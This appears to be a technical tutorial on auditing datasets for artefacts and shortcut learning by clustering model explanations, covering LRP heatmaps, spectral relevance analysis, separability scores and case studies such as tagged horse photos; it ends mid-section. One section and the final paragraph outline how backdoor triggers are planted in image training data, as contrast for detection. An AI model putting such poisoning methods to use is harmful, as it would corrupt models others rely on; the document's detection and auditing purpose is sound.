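# Finding dataset artefacts and data-quality problems by analysing model explanations

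## Dataset artefacts and why test scores miss them

A dataset artefact is a feature that predicts the label because of how people collected, processed or labelled the data, and not because of the task. Suppose a photo agency stamps its pictures, and most pictures of one class came from that agency. A classifier (a model that assigns each input to one of several classes) can then get most of that class right by detecting the stamp. A classifier that does this will score well on test pictures from the same dataset and badly on pictures from elsewhere.

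Artefacts are hard to find by looking at the data, because hardly anyone looks at all of it. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen et al., 2019) reports that about a fifth of the horse pictures in one benchmark of 9,963 photographs had a source tag, which researchers overlooked until they examined what a model was using. Researchers can instead compute an explanation of what drove each of many predictions, then search the explanations for patterns that a person who knows the task would not expect.

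### Artefacts, confounders and wrong labels

An artefact produces a spurious correlation, which is an association between a feature and a label that holds in the dataset but is unreliable outside it. Not all spurious correlations come from artefacts. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) separates correlations that sampling introduced from correlations that exist in the world but that the developer does not want the model to use. Its running example is a classifier for waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds do appear in front of water more often, so even a perfectly random sample of bird photographs would show this correlation. If a photographer's signature happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures, that correlation comes from how the pictures were collected. Both correlations can mislead a model, but only the signature is an artefact, and better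 sampling would remove it.

In causal analysis, a confounder is a common cause of two things, which makes them correlated even though neither causes the other. In the stamped pictures, the confounder is the agency, which determined the stamp and, through its choice of subjects, the class. Many machine-learning papers instead use the word for the stamp itself. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* recommends keeping to the causal sense. That sense is also useful in practice, because an agency may leave several traces on its pictures, such as a typical resolution as well as a stamp, and erasing the stamp doesn't change the resolution.

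A label error is a simpler problem, in which the input is fine but the recorded answer is wrong. Scattered errors add noise and give a model little to exploit. Systematic errors can create an artefact, for instance if an annotator labelled every picture containing snow as "wolf".

Clever Hans behaviour means getting right answers by relying on an artefact. It is named after a horse that drew crowds in Berlin in the early 1900s by tapping out the answers to sums. Pfungst showed in *Clever Hans* that the horse was responding to slight head movements of the questioner. In tests with large blinders, it was right 89% of the time when it could see the questioner and 6% when it could not. Much of the technical literature calls the equivalent in models "shortcut learning".

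### Accident or attack

Someone can also plant a misleading feature on purpose. In a backdoor attack, the attacker alters a small share of the training examples, typically by adding a fixed pattern, called the trigger, and changing the label to a class the attacker chooses. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) put a small red square on 1% of the images in a training set and gave all of those images the same label. A model trained on such data outputs the attacker's class when an input contains the red square and otherwise behaves normally.

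Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, distinguish naturally occurring artefacts from triggers planted by an attacker according to which images contain them. A natural artefact appears in images of one class, or a few, alongside genuine evidence for that class, so it affects the output less and is harder to detect. A trigger appears in images from other classes that have been falsely labelled as the attacker's class, so those images contain no other evidence for that label.

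That describes the standard attack, but an attacker can also plant a trigger without changing any labels. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and kept the correct labels. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the model towards "cat". They also found a trigger that nobody had planted. Adding a tennis ball to a picture of another object can be enough to make the model answer "tennis ball". They conclude that without assumptions about the data, no method can tell a trigger from an ordinary feature. A search for artefacts may well find a backdoor, but the explanations will not show who put the feature there. Finding that out requires records of where the data came from.

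### Why a held-out test set inherits the problem

The standard check on a classifier is to set aside a random part of the data, train on the rest, and measure accuracy on the part set aside. This exposes a model that has only memorised its training examples, but it doesn't expose artefacts, because the test images come from the same collection and contain the same artefacts in the same proportions.

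In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules separate the two: the object's shape, its position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three do well on a test set drawn the same way, so the test score cannot show which one the network learned. When the researchers moved the objects around, accuracy fell to the level of guessing, because the network had learned position.

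An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose 80% of a class's images carry a mark, and the model recognises 99% of the marked images and 55% of the unmarked ones. A test set with 1,000 images of that class then gives these counts:

| Images of the class | Number | Recognised | Share recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the mark | 800 | 792 | 99% |
| Without the mark | 200 | 110 | 55% |
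| All | 1,000 | 902 | 90.2% |

Recall is the share of a class that the model recognises. In the test split, 80% of the class's images carry the mark, and the model recognises 99% of those and 55% of the rest, so recall is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 90.2%. At a site whose images carry no mark but otherwise resemble the unmarked test images, recall is 55%. If m is the share of marked images, recall is 0.55 + 0.44m, and a random split keeps m very close to 0.8. In a test set of this size, chance variation in m typically moves recall by about half a percentage point. Repeating the random split therefore barely changes the result, and using a larger test set only gives a more precise estimate of the same misleading figure.

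The table would reveal the problem immediately, since 90 of the 98 misses are unmarked images, but drawing it up requires someone to have noticed the mark and recorded which images have it. Better test sets also require knowing about the problem in advance. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) evaluates models on the original test set, on a balanced one in which the label and the unwanted feature are uncorrelated, and on an inverted one in which 95% of the samples have combinations that were rare in training. A model free of the problem should score about the same on all three, but nobody can build the balanced and inverted sets without knowing which feature to balance. Delzer and Bender (2026) note in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that the validation set, which developers use to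 choose between versions of a model, often contains the same spurious correlation as the training data, so scores stay high during model selection too.

A widely used collection of real and fake news articles closely resembles the invented case. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, found the name of one news agency in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones, because the compilers had taken all the real articles from that agency. The subject field alone separated the two classes perfectly. Under a naive split, 19.4% of the test articles also occurred word for word in the training set. After Verma removed the agency name, the subject field and the duplicates, the F1 score (a combination of precision and recall with a maximum of 1) of a simple word-counting classifier fell only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. The agency's house style, spread over thousands of words, was still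 enough to tell the classes apart.

DistilBERT, a compact pretrained language model, did even better on the collection's own split, scoring 0.9993. Verma then tried the models on LIAR, an independent set of political claims labelled by fact-checkers. They scored 0.54 to 0.57 at ranking false claims above true ones, where 0.5 is chance. Part of this drop may come from the change of genre, since LIAR consists of short statements rather than articles. But DistilBERT's score also fell far more than the simple classifier's when Verma changed only the topics within the original collection, which suggests that the stronger model had fitted the source of the articles more closely.

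### From one explanation to thousands

Audits use four kinds of explanation, including feature attributions and concepts. A feature attribution scores how much each part of an input contributed to one prediction. For an image, the scores form a heatmap of the same shape, which may highlight a stamp in the corner. A concept is a property that the model represents internally, such as stripes or a watermark, wherever it appears in the input. Concepts help when the suspicious feature has no fixed place, such as a colour cast over the whole picture.

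Some explanations identify the training examples that most influenced a model. An influence function, for example, estimates how much one training example changed the model's loss (its measured error) on another example. If the examples that most helped the model with a picture of a ship all have captions in the same font, the font is worth checking. Another kind of explanation is written reasoning, the text in which a language model sets out steps towards its answer. It is the easiest kind to read, but it is also model output and is not guaranteed to mention the feature that decided the answer.

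Any of these can explain a single prediction, but a single explanation is a poor basis for judging a model. Delzer and Bender point out that an explanation can look entirely valid because that input happens not to contain the artefact. With the mark on 80% of the images, an auditor would quickly find it. If it were on only 1% of them, a random sample of 100 images would have about a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of containing no marked image, and an auditor who did see the mark once in the heatmaps would probably take it for an oddity.

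Comparing thousands of explanations shows whether an oddity in one of them recurs in others. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that their neural network identified aeroplanes partly by the padding that software had added at the image borders to make the pictures square. They had missed this when inspecting heatmaps for all twenty classes of their photograph benchmark by hand, and noticed it only after an algorithm had clustered the heatmaps. Pooling individual explanations can therefore reveal something that nobody thought to look for. Methods that test how a whole model responds to a given concept also look beyond the single case, but Anders and colleagues point out that the auditor must already have the concept in mind.

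### Correlation, reliance and legitimacy

A group of similar explanations may point to an artefact that harms the model, but it is not enough to establish one. That requires checking separately whether the feature behind the explanations correlates with the label, whether the model relies on it, and whether using it is illegitimate for the task.

The correlation between a word and a label can be measured by counting examples in the dataset. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) gives an example from MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model must decide whether one sentence contradicts the other, follows from it, or neither. The word "never" has an odds ratio of 2.86 for contradiction, so the odds of that label are nearly three times as high when the word is present. This doesn't show whether any given model uses the word.

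Reliance is how much a model's output changes when someone adds or removes a feature and leaves the rest of the input unchanged. Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model rewrite sentence pairs to remove a suspect cue while preserving the relation between the sentences, and then measured the shift in the classifier's output. The model BERT relied on nine of the ten cues that correlated with a label, and the closely related RoBERTa relied on six, although both had trained on the same data. In a separate test on sentiment classification, the model relied on none of the correlated cues. In the invented example, the gap between 99% and 55% suggests that the model relies on the mark, but the unmarked pictures might simply be older and blurrier. Only removing the mark from marked pictures would show whether the model relies on it.

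A model's reliance on misleading cues can also come from outside the dataset under study. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested fifteen large models that answer questions about images, none of which they had trained on the task. An umbrella in a sunlit scene, for instance, can lead such a model to answer that it is raining. Accuracy was roughly 30 to 50 percentage points lower on images with a misleading cue than on ordinary ones. The researchers built the image collection from one model's errors and kept only cues that lowered accuracy by at least 30 points for at least one of three models. The results therefore show that broad pretraining does not remove the problem, but they are weak evidence of how often it occurs.

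What reliance costs can be written down. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) does so for models that predict a number. Let h be the model's output, y the true value, and h̄ the output averaged over the values of the spurious feature while the legitimate features stay fixed. The expected squared error in use then splits in two:

E[(h − y)²] = E[(h̄ − y)²] + E[(h − h̄)²]

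The last term is the variation in the output that the spurious feature causes. It is positive whenever the model relies on that feature, so averaging out that reliance would reduce the model's error. The derivation assumes that, after deployment, the feature adds no information about y beyond what the legitimate features give. If a stamp keeps some of its predictive value, ignoring it may lower accuracy.

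Statistics alone cannot show whether a model may legitimately use a correlation, because that depends on what the model is for. A background that misleads a classifier of bird species is the right evidence for a classifier of habitats, although the pixels and correlations are identical in both cases. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers to see what researchers mean when they call a correlation spurious. Only 12 papers used a causal definition. Researchers more often meant that the correlation fails to generalise (126 papers), is irrelevant to the task (104), causes harm (80) or is not one a human would use (53), with some papers counted more than once. These standards can conflict. The height of the tide and the brightness of the night both depend on the moon, and neither causes the other, so the link between them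 is spurious by the causal definition. But one predicts the other tolerably well and will continue to do so, so the link is not spurious in the sense of failing to generalise.

Someone who knows the domain has to decide whether a feature is an artefact. An engineer can establish that a surgical instrument in view predicts a stage of disease, but a clinician is needed to recognise that the link comes from hospital routine. For this reason, the checklist in *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) calls for clinical expertise as well as correlation analyses and controlled changes to the input. An outsider can also make the reverse mistake and discard a feature that looks irrelevant but that a specialist would have used.

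### The order of work in an audit

An auditor begins with a trained model and computes explanations for many of its predictions, often one class at a time. Software then groups similar explanations and ranks the groups so that those most likely to reflect an artefact come first. Someone who knows the domain reads the examples in the top groups and tries to identify what they have in common. This produces a list of candidate artefacts, which nobody has yet checked.

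Before repairing the data, the auditor counts how often the feature occurs with the label across the dataset. The auditor also adds the feature to inputs that lack it, removes it from inputs that have it, and measures how the model's output changes. If the model relies on the feature and the domain expert rules it out as evidence, the team removes it from the data or collects pictures that break its link with the label. They then retrain the model and repeat the audit on the new model. Verma's news classifier scored nearly as well without the agency's name.

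## Grouping heatmaps to find a model's strategies

Before clustering heatmaps, an auditor chooses a model, a set of images, an output to explain and an attribution method. These choices limit which artefacts can show up, and a bad choice is hard to notice later because the software returns clusters either way.

### Model, images and output

Heatmaps show what one trained model uses, so they can reveal only the artefacts that this model has learned. Anders and colleagues trained ten small networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and for each network they coloured 20% of the images of one digit. Most of the networks learned to associate the colour with that digit. The networks trained with coloured 2s or coloured 4s barely learned the association, and their heatmaps did not separate coloured digits from white ones, although the colour was just as common in their data.

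An auditor vetting a model should therefore explain that model itself, with the same preprocessing it will have in deployment. If the goal is to clean a dataset, training a second model with a different architecture can also help, because it may learn artefacts that the first one did not.

Choosing between training and held-out images involves a trade-off. The training set is usually the largest part of the data, so a rare mark is most likely to form a visible group there. But a large network can memorise training images. In one experiment by Delzer and Bender, a network had to judge the brightness of a small square, and the background's brightness matched the label in 98% of the images. The network classified every training image correctly, including the few exceptions, but its accuracy on new images was only 1.8% in the worst group. It had evidently memorised the exceptions, so their heatmaps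 would be a poor guide to how it handles similar new images. Held-out images avoid this problem, but there are fewer of them. Delzer and Bender explained both training and validation images, while Lapuschkin and colleagues used the test set.

A classifier has one output per class, and each output gives a different heatmap for the same picture. Auditors usually take all the images with a given label, including those the model gets wrong, and explain the output for that label. If they explained the predicted class instead, a horse picture misclassified as a car would add a heatmap for the car output to the horse group.

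### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Most of the work on clustering heatmaps uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the model's output among the pixels. Let f(x) be the output for image x, and let R_p be the score, or relevance, of pixel p. The conservation rule is that the scores sum to the output:

Σ_p R_p = f(x)

LRP starts at the output and works back one layer at a time. If neuron i has activation a_i and feeds neuron j through a weight w_ij, its contribution to j is z_ij = a_i w_ij. Each neuron passes its relevance back to its inputs in proportion to their contributions, and an input adds up what it receives from all the neurons it feeds:

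R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) R_j

The sum in the denominator runs over all the inputs k of neuron j. Suppose a neuron has relevance 8 and two inputs, which contributed 3 and 1. The inputs receive 6 and 2. If they had contributed 3 and −1, they would receive 12 and −4. These still add up to 8, but the individual scores are larger, and they grow without limit as the positive and negative contributions get closer to cancelling out. A variant called the ε-rule prevents this by adding a small constant to the denominator, which loses a little relevance. Another variant, the γ-rule, favours positive contributions. Anders and colleagues use the ε-rule near the output, the γ-rule in the middle layers and a separate rule for the pixels.

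The relevance rule used for the lowest layer can determine whether an artefact is visible in a heatmap. Under the basic formula, a pixel with value zero contributes nothing, so it gets no relevance. Lapuschkin and colleagues had this problem with video games, where the background is black, and switched to a rule for that layer that depends only on the weights. A black bar across a photograph would cause the same problem in any model that represents black as zero.

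Integrated Gradients, another common attribution method, has a similar limitation. It compares the image x with a baseline x′, often an all-black picture. Pixel p's score is (x_p − x′_p) times the average gradient of f with respect to that pixel along the straight line from x′ to x, so a pixel that equals the baseline always scores zero. The scores sum to f(x) − f(x′).

Grad-CAM works on a late layer of a convolutional network, where each channel forms a coarse map of the image. It weights each map by the average gradient of the class output over that map, adds the weighted maps together and sets negative values to zero. It is quick, but it has no conservation rule. Its heatmap often has only 7 by 7 cells, so a small stamp can blend into whatever is next to it. The clustering described below works with heatmaps from all three methods.

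The choice of explanation method can change the findings considerably. Lapuschkin and colleagues followed a network as it learned to play the video game Breakout, in which skilled players dig a tunnel through a wall of bricks. LRP assigned increasing relevance to the tunnel as training went on. Maps of the plain gradient, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each pixel, gave the tunnel no weight at any stage.

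Heatmaps from separate training runs may not be comparable, even when the method is fixed. *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (2026) applied LRP to transformers that classify EEG recordings, which measure electrical activity at the scalp. The sign of the relevance flipped between runs, but its absolute value formed stable patterns for each task. An auditor who pooled signed heatmaps from several such runs could find two clusters for one strategy. Clustering the absolute values would avoid this, but would also erase the difference between evidence for a class and evidence against it.

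### The steps of spectral relevance analysis

Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) in 2019. It sorts the heatmaps of one class into groups. Each group is meant to correspond to a strategy, meaning a recurring pattern in the parts of the picture that the model uses.

After computing the heatmaps, the researchers shrank each one to a 20-by-20 grid by adding up the relevance inside each cell. This gives every heatmap the same shape and leaves its total relevance unchanged. It also makes the later steps faster and less sensitive to small shifts.

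The next step builds a graph in which each heatmap is a point. The software links two heatmaps if either is among the k nearest neighbours of the other. Lapuschkin and colleagues set k to log n for n images, which is about 7 for 1,000 images. A matrix W records the links, with a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 for every other pair. A diagonal matrix D holds the number of links that each heatmap has. From these the software computes the normalised Laplacian, where I is the identity matrix:

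L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2)

Delzer and Bender write it as I − D⁻¹W, which has the same eigenvalues. An eigenvalue of L is a number λ for which some non-zero vector v satisfies Lv = λv. L has exactly one zero eigenvalue for each part of the graph that has no link to the rest. Real heatmaps rarely fall into separate parts, but if only a few links join two groups, the corresponding eigenvalue stays close to zero. The auditor sorts the eigenvalues from smallest to largest and looks for a jump, called the eigengap. The number of eigenvalues before the jump is the suggested number of clusters.

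For example, suppose six heatmaps form two groups of three, and k is 2 (log 6 rounded to the nearest whole number). Each heatmap then links to the other two in its group, so the graph is two separate triangles. Every heatmap has two links, so L is I − W/2. The W of a single triangle has eigenvalues 2, −1 and −1, so its L has eigenvalues 0, 1.5 and 1.5. Two triangles give each of these twice. The table also shows what happens when a stray link joins the triangles, and when k is 5, so that every heatmap links to every other.

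| Links among the six heatmaps | Eigenvalues of L | Largest gap | Clusters suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate triangles | 0, 0, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | after the second | 2 |
| Two triangles and one stray link | 0, 0.20, 1.17, 1.5, 1.5, 1.63 | after the second | 2 |
| Every pair linked | 0, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 | after the first | 1 |

The eigenvalues suggest how many clusters there are, and the eigenvectors (the vectors v) show which cluster each heatmap belongs to. The software places the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues side by side as the columns of a table, called the spectral embedding. Each row gives the coordinates of one heatmap. With two separate triangles, heatmaps from the same triangle have identical coordinates. A standard clustering algorithm such as k-means can then use the coordinates to assign each heatmap to a cluster.

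The last, optional step is to plot the heatmaps as points on a plane using t-SNE or UMAP, which place similar items close together. Delzer and Bender found this step necessary. Automatic clustering of the spectral embedding almost never gave them usable labels, possibly because their groups differed so much in size, and outlining clusters on the plot by hand worked much better. UMAP separated the groups more sharply than t-SNE but tended to split the largest group, which could mislead an auditor who doesn't know how many strategies to expect. Delzer and Bender recommend looking at several plots together.

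### The source tag on the horse pictures

Lapuschkin and colleagues first applied SpRAy to PASCAL VOC 2007, the photograph benchmark with source tags on some of its horse pictures. They compared a Fisher-vector classifier with an ImageNet-pretrained deep neural network that they fine-tuned on PASCAL VOC. The Fisher-vector classifier is an older design that describes small patches of the image, summarises the descriptions over eight areas, and passes the summary to a linear classifier.

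The Fisher-vector model had an average precision of 80.5% for horses, and the network had 81.6%. Average precision measures how well a model ranks pictures of horses above the rest. By this measure, the two models recognise horses about equally well.

The heatmaps showed the network's relevance on the horse and rider, while the Fisher-vector model's relevance on tagged pictures was mostly on the tag in the lower left corner. When the researchers erased the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher-vector model no longer recognised a horse, and the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher-vector model's prediction changed to "horse".

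A few edited pictures can show that the tag can decide the answer, but not how often it does, so the researchers also compared recall on tagged and untagged horse pictures across the test set. The Fisher-vector model's recall was considerably higher with the tag, while the network's changed little. The tagged pictures all came from one horse-themed website and may differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the tag's effect. Together with the edited pictures, though, it is strong evidence that the Fisher-vector model relies on the tag.

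The researchers already knew about the tag from inspecting heatmaps by hand, so the horses were a test of SpRAy on a known artefact. For the Fisher-vector model it found four strategies:

- detecting a horse and rider
- detecting the tag in portrait-format pictures
- detecting the tag in landscape-format pictures
- detecting hurdles and other surroundings of show jumping

The tag accounts for two of the four clusters, presumably because fitting tall and wide pictures to the same square puts it in different grid cells. The number of clusters is therefore not a reliable count of artefacts.

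The hurdles show why heatmaps are useful as well as scores. Both models did better on horse pictures that contained a hurdle, so comparing recall alone would suggest that both rely on hurdles. But only the Fisher-vector model's heatmaps highlighted the hurdles, while the network's highlighted the horse and the rider's knees. Photographs with hurdles tend to show the horse from the front in mid-jump, which may be an easy view to recognise.

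Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the contrast between the models partly to their design. The Fisher-vector model keeps separate features for each area of the picture, so it can easily exploit anything that always appears in the same corner. The network was pretrained on ImageNet, whose classes include zebras and sorrel horses, so it already had features for the animals themselves. The models differed in the same way on boats. The Fisher-vector model recognised boats mainly by the water in the lower part of the picture, and it classified a shipwreck on dry land as an aeroplane. For the network, the outline of the wreck still counted as evidence for a boat.

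### The padding around the aeroplanes

The network had its own artefact, border padding, which manual inspection had missed. For the class "aeroplane", the smallest eigenvalues from the network's heatmaps had several large gaps between them. The t-SNE plot showed a small, separate cluster of heatmaps with relevance along the top and bottom edges of the image.

The problem came from preprocessing, which scaled each photograph to 256 pixels on its longer side and then repeated the edge pixels until the picture was square. In a photograph of an aeroplane in flight, this adds smooth bands of blue above and below. The original files did not contain this padding, so searching them would not have revealed the problem. Auditing only the Fisher-vector model could not have revealed it either, because that model accepts pictures of any shape and needs no padding.

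To check the finding, the researchers replaced the repeated pixels with other kinds of padding and measured the change in the network's output for "aeroplane". On aeroplane pictures, every alternative lowered the average output. Random noise lowered it most, and a sky-blue fill far less. They also tested all the pictures without an aeroplane label. In these, bands of plain colour raised the aeroplane output. The increase was larger in the roughly 3,800 landscape pictures, which are padded at the top and bottom, than in the roughly 900 portrait pictures, which are padded at the sides. This agrees with the heatmaps, where the top and bottom edges had the strongest relevance.

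This is stronger evidence than exists for most suspected artefacts, because the researchers changed only the padding and did so on every test picture. However, the network used the padding only as a secondary cue for recognising aeroplanes, and most of the relevance was on the aeroplanes themselves. The researchers expect the harm to appear elsewhere, for instance as false alarms from a camera pointed at an empty sky.

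### Why researchers cluster heatmaps and not pictures

For comparison, Lapuschkin and colleagues also tried the simpler method of clustering the pictures directly. The horse pictures formed a single connected cloud, arranged by scene layout and colour, because the tag covers too few pixels to have much effect on the distance between two photographs. But the tag receives much of the relevance in the Fisher-vector model's heatmaps, so it strongly affects the distance between two heatmaps, and clustering the heatmaps separated the tagged pictures from the rest.

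The aeroplane pictures did form clusters, one of aeroplanes in a blue sky and one of aeroplanes on the ground. This division is real but gives no information about the model. Grouping the heatmaps separated out the blue-sky pictures in which the network used the border.

A heatmap in effect weights each pixel by how much the model used it. A small mark counts for a lot if the output depends on it, while anything the model ignores drops out, whether it is background or an artefact. For example, the network's horse heatmaps formed one cloud with no cluster for the tag, although the tag was in the same pictures.

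### How preparation can hide an artefact

SpRAy compares heatmaps cell by cell, so it works best when an artefact is always in the same place. Aligning the images can make the artefact's position vary. In *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) trained networks to tell brain scans of patients with Alzheimer's disease from scans of healthy controls. They clustered the heatmaps twice, once in each scan's own coordinates and once after warping the heatmaps to fit a standard brain.

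For a network trained on scans with the skull removed, the unwarped heatmaps fell into groups that seemed to reflect the outline and volume of the brain. After warping, these groups merged. The researchers conclude that this kind of processing may hide features that depend on position.

But another of their networks had an extra training objective that rewarded relevance inside the brain, and its heatmaps matched the division into patients and controls only after warping. The two networks had almost the same accuracy, 77% and 76%. Since warping hid a pattern in one case and revealed one in the other, it makes sense to cluster the heatmaps both with and without warping and compare the results.

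Downsizing a heatmap can hide an artefact because it adds up all the relevance in each cell. If a stamp has a relevance of +5 and the object next to it has −5, a cell that contains both has a total of zero. The Fisher-vector model worked on pictures up to 480 pixels long, so with 20 cells to a side, a cell could be 24 pixels long, large enough to contain a small mark. Lapuschkin and colleagues got much the same clusters with grids of 5, 10 and 50 cells to a side, which suggests that grid size matters little for artefacts as dominant as the source tag. It could easily matter for fainter ones, and an auditor can check this with little effort by repeating the analysis on a finer grid.

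Under the conservation rule, LRP scores sum to the model's output, so a picture with a high output has larger scores overall. Two heatmaps with the same pattern but different totals can therefore be far apart, and the clusters may partly reflect how strongly the model responded. Dividing each heatmap by its total absolute relevance removes this difference.

The neighbour count, k, sets a minimum size for a group. Every heatmap must link to k others, so a group with k or fewer members must have links to the rest of the data. With 1,000 images and k at 7, a group of fewer than eight marked pictures cannot form a separate part of the graph, however distinctive their heatmaps are. The last row of the toy table shows an extreme case, where a k of 5 merges two perfectly distinct groups of three. A very low k breaks coherent groups into fragments. Lapuschkin and colleagues kept k at log n, so their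 results don't show how much the choice of k matters on real photographs.

Software often sums the relevance of the red, green and blue channels to draw one heatmap, which can lose information about colour. For example, a pixel in a red digit might have a relevance of 0.9 in the red channel and none in the others, while a pixel in a white digit has 0.3 in each channel. Both sum to 0.9, so the summed heatmaps may not show that a model uses red as a shortcut. Anders and colleagues kept the three channels separate in their experiment with coloured digits for this reason.

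Some features, such as a colour cast and a background texture, cover the same pixels however carefully the auditor prepares the heatmaps. For such cases, Delzer and Bender computed relevance for the units of an inner layer instead of the pixels. They found that the choice of layer affected the quality of the groups more than any other setting. For the brightness of a plain background, a middle layer worked better than a late one. For most of their other datasets, one of the last two layers before the output worked best. They found the right layer by trial and error, and they doubt that someone who didn't know what to look for could have reproduced their results.

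They also found that easy-to-read heatmaps of face photographs often led to poor clusters, while rather messy heatmaps of the simple squares led to good ones. Good clusters seemed to depend on patterns being consistent within a group and different between groups. An auditor should therefore judge a setting by its clusters, not by how convincing a few heatmaps look.

### Software in 2026

The main tools are three open-source Python packages, which Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2026) describe in *Software for dataset-wide XAI*. Zennit computes LRP and other attributions for models written in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. CoRelAy does the downsizing, builds the graph, and computes the eigenvalues and clusters. ViRelAy displays the pictures, heatmaps and clusters side by side in a browser and lets the user select groups by hand. An earlier account, *Software for Dataset-wide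 XAI* (2021), reports that the three packages had processed millions of ImageNet pictures.

All three packages were in use or newly documented in 2026, but the evidence of active maintenance is from 2025. As of late August 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed 21 July as the date of the latest change to CoRelAy's code. It also lists a version 1.0.0 release of ViRelAy. The journal article on the packages appeared in January 2026, and Delzer and Bender used ViRelAy and an extension of Zennit for their 2026 study. A team starting an audit now should check the date of each package's latest release and test the packages with its own version of PyTorch.

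Only the attribution step of SpRAy needs specialised software. Lapuschkin and colleagues used scikit-learn, a general machine-learning library, for spectral clustering and t-SNE, so a team that can produce heatmaps can do the rest without CoRelAy or ViRelAy.

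## Ranking classes and clusters for human inspection

The photograph benchmark with the tagged horses has twenty classes, so a patient auditor can look through every cluster. The standard version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and Anders and colleagues got 32 clusters from just one of them. If every class had that many, inspecting all 32,000 clusters at two minutes each would take more than 1,000 hours. An auditor of a large dataset therefore needs to rank the classes, and the clusters within each class.

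The choice of score matters because it determines which clusters a person looks at first. Nobody is likely to read to the bottom of a list of 32,000 clusters, so an artefact with a low rank will probably stay in the data.

### The separability score

In a study that first appeared in 2019, Anders and colleagues rank classes by a separability score, τ, which measures how cleanly a class's heatmaps fall into groups. If a model relies on a stamp in some pictures of a class and on the object in the rest, the heatmaps of the stamped pictures should lie close together and far from the others.

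Suppose each heatmap i has a single coordinate x_i, such as its value in one column of the spectral embedding. Let μ be the mean over the whole class, and let cluster c have n_c members with mean μ_c. The total scatter of the heatmaps around μ then splits into two parts:

Σ_i (x_i − μ)² = Σ_c Σ_(i in c) (x_i − μ_c)² + Σ_c n_c (μ_c − μ)²

The first part is the within-cluster scatter, S_w, and the second is the between-cluster scatter, S_b. No cross term remains, because the deviations from a cluster's own mean add up to zero. The ratio S_b/S_w is large when the clusters are tight and far apart. Since nobody knows the right number of clusters in advance, the score averages this ratio over M different clusterings of the same heatmaps:

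τ = (1/M) Σ_m S_b(m) / S_w(m)

With several coordinates, S_w and S_b become matrices. The ratio is then usually replaced by the trace of S_w⁻¹S_b, a measure from Fisher discriminant analysis. This trace is the sum of the ratios along the directions that best separate the clusters.

Here are two invented classes of six heatmaps each, clustered once into two groups and once into three:

| Coordinates of the heatmaps | S_b/S_w, two clusters | S_b/S_w, three clusters | τ |
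|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 8, 9, 10 | 96/4 = 24 | 97.5/2.5 = 39 | 31.5 |
| 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 54/16 = 3.4 | 64/6 = 10.7 | 7.0 |

The first class has two obvious groups, and its τ is more than four times as high as the second's. The second class is evenly spread with no groups, but it scores 7.0 because a clustering algorithm will split any data into clusters. So τ can rank classes, but no particular value of it indicates an artefact. Both ratios also rise when the number of clusters goes from two to three, because the best split into more clusters has less scatter within them. The scores are therefore comparable only if the auditor uses the same numbers of clusters for every class.

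The size of a group also matters. For two clusters a distance d apart, one holding a share p of the n heatmaps, S_b equals n·p(1 − p)·d². A group with 2% of the images contributes about a thirteenth as much as one with half of them at the same distance. The spectral embedding largely compensates for this, because each eigenvector has a fixed length, so a small group that stands well apart gets large coordinates. But an artefact on every image of a class adds nothing to τ, because all the heatmaps share it and it creates no separate group. The agency's name in Verma's real news articles is nearly such an artefact.

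### Coloured digits and ImageNet classes

Anders and colleagues first tried the score, τ, on their ten MNIST networks with coloured digits, where they knew which digit was coloured. If τ works as intended, that digit should stand out from the other nine whenever the network has learned to use the colour.

τ singled out most of the digits whose colour the networks had learned, but not all. It failed to single out the 8s, even though the network trained with coloured 8s had learned the association, unlike the networks for the 2s and 4s. An auditor who opened only the highest-scoring classes would have missed this artefact. This was also an easy test, with a bold artefact, ten classes and simple images.

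ImageNet has no record of which classes contain artefacts, so the researchers ranked its classes by τ and inspected 103 of them by hand: the 20 with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest, and 63 chosen at random. They needed the last two groups to test the ranking. Inspecting the top 20 alone would show that artefacts exist there, but not whether an auditor could have done as well by opening classes at random.

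The inspection found artefacts in the classes laptop, garbage truck, stole (a long shawl) and carton. For garbage trucks and cartons, the suspicious feature is a watermark. These classes contain ordinary photographs from the web, so the approach also works beyond digits and laboratory set-ups. The inspection left out about 900 classes, so it doesn't show how many artefacts ImageNet contains.

### Why an outlier detector is no substitute

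Anders and colleagues tested whether an auditor could skip the clustering and look for images that are unusual for their class. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. To create an ordinary artefact, they put a 3-by-3-pixel patch on a quarter of the aeroplane pictures. For comparison, they built a backdoor by labelling marked pictures of other things "aeroplane".

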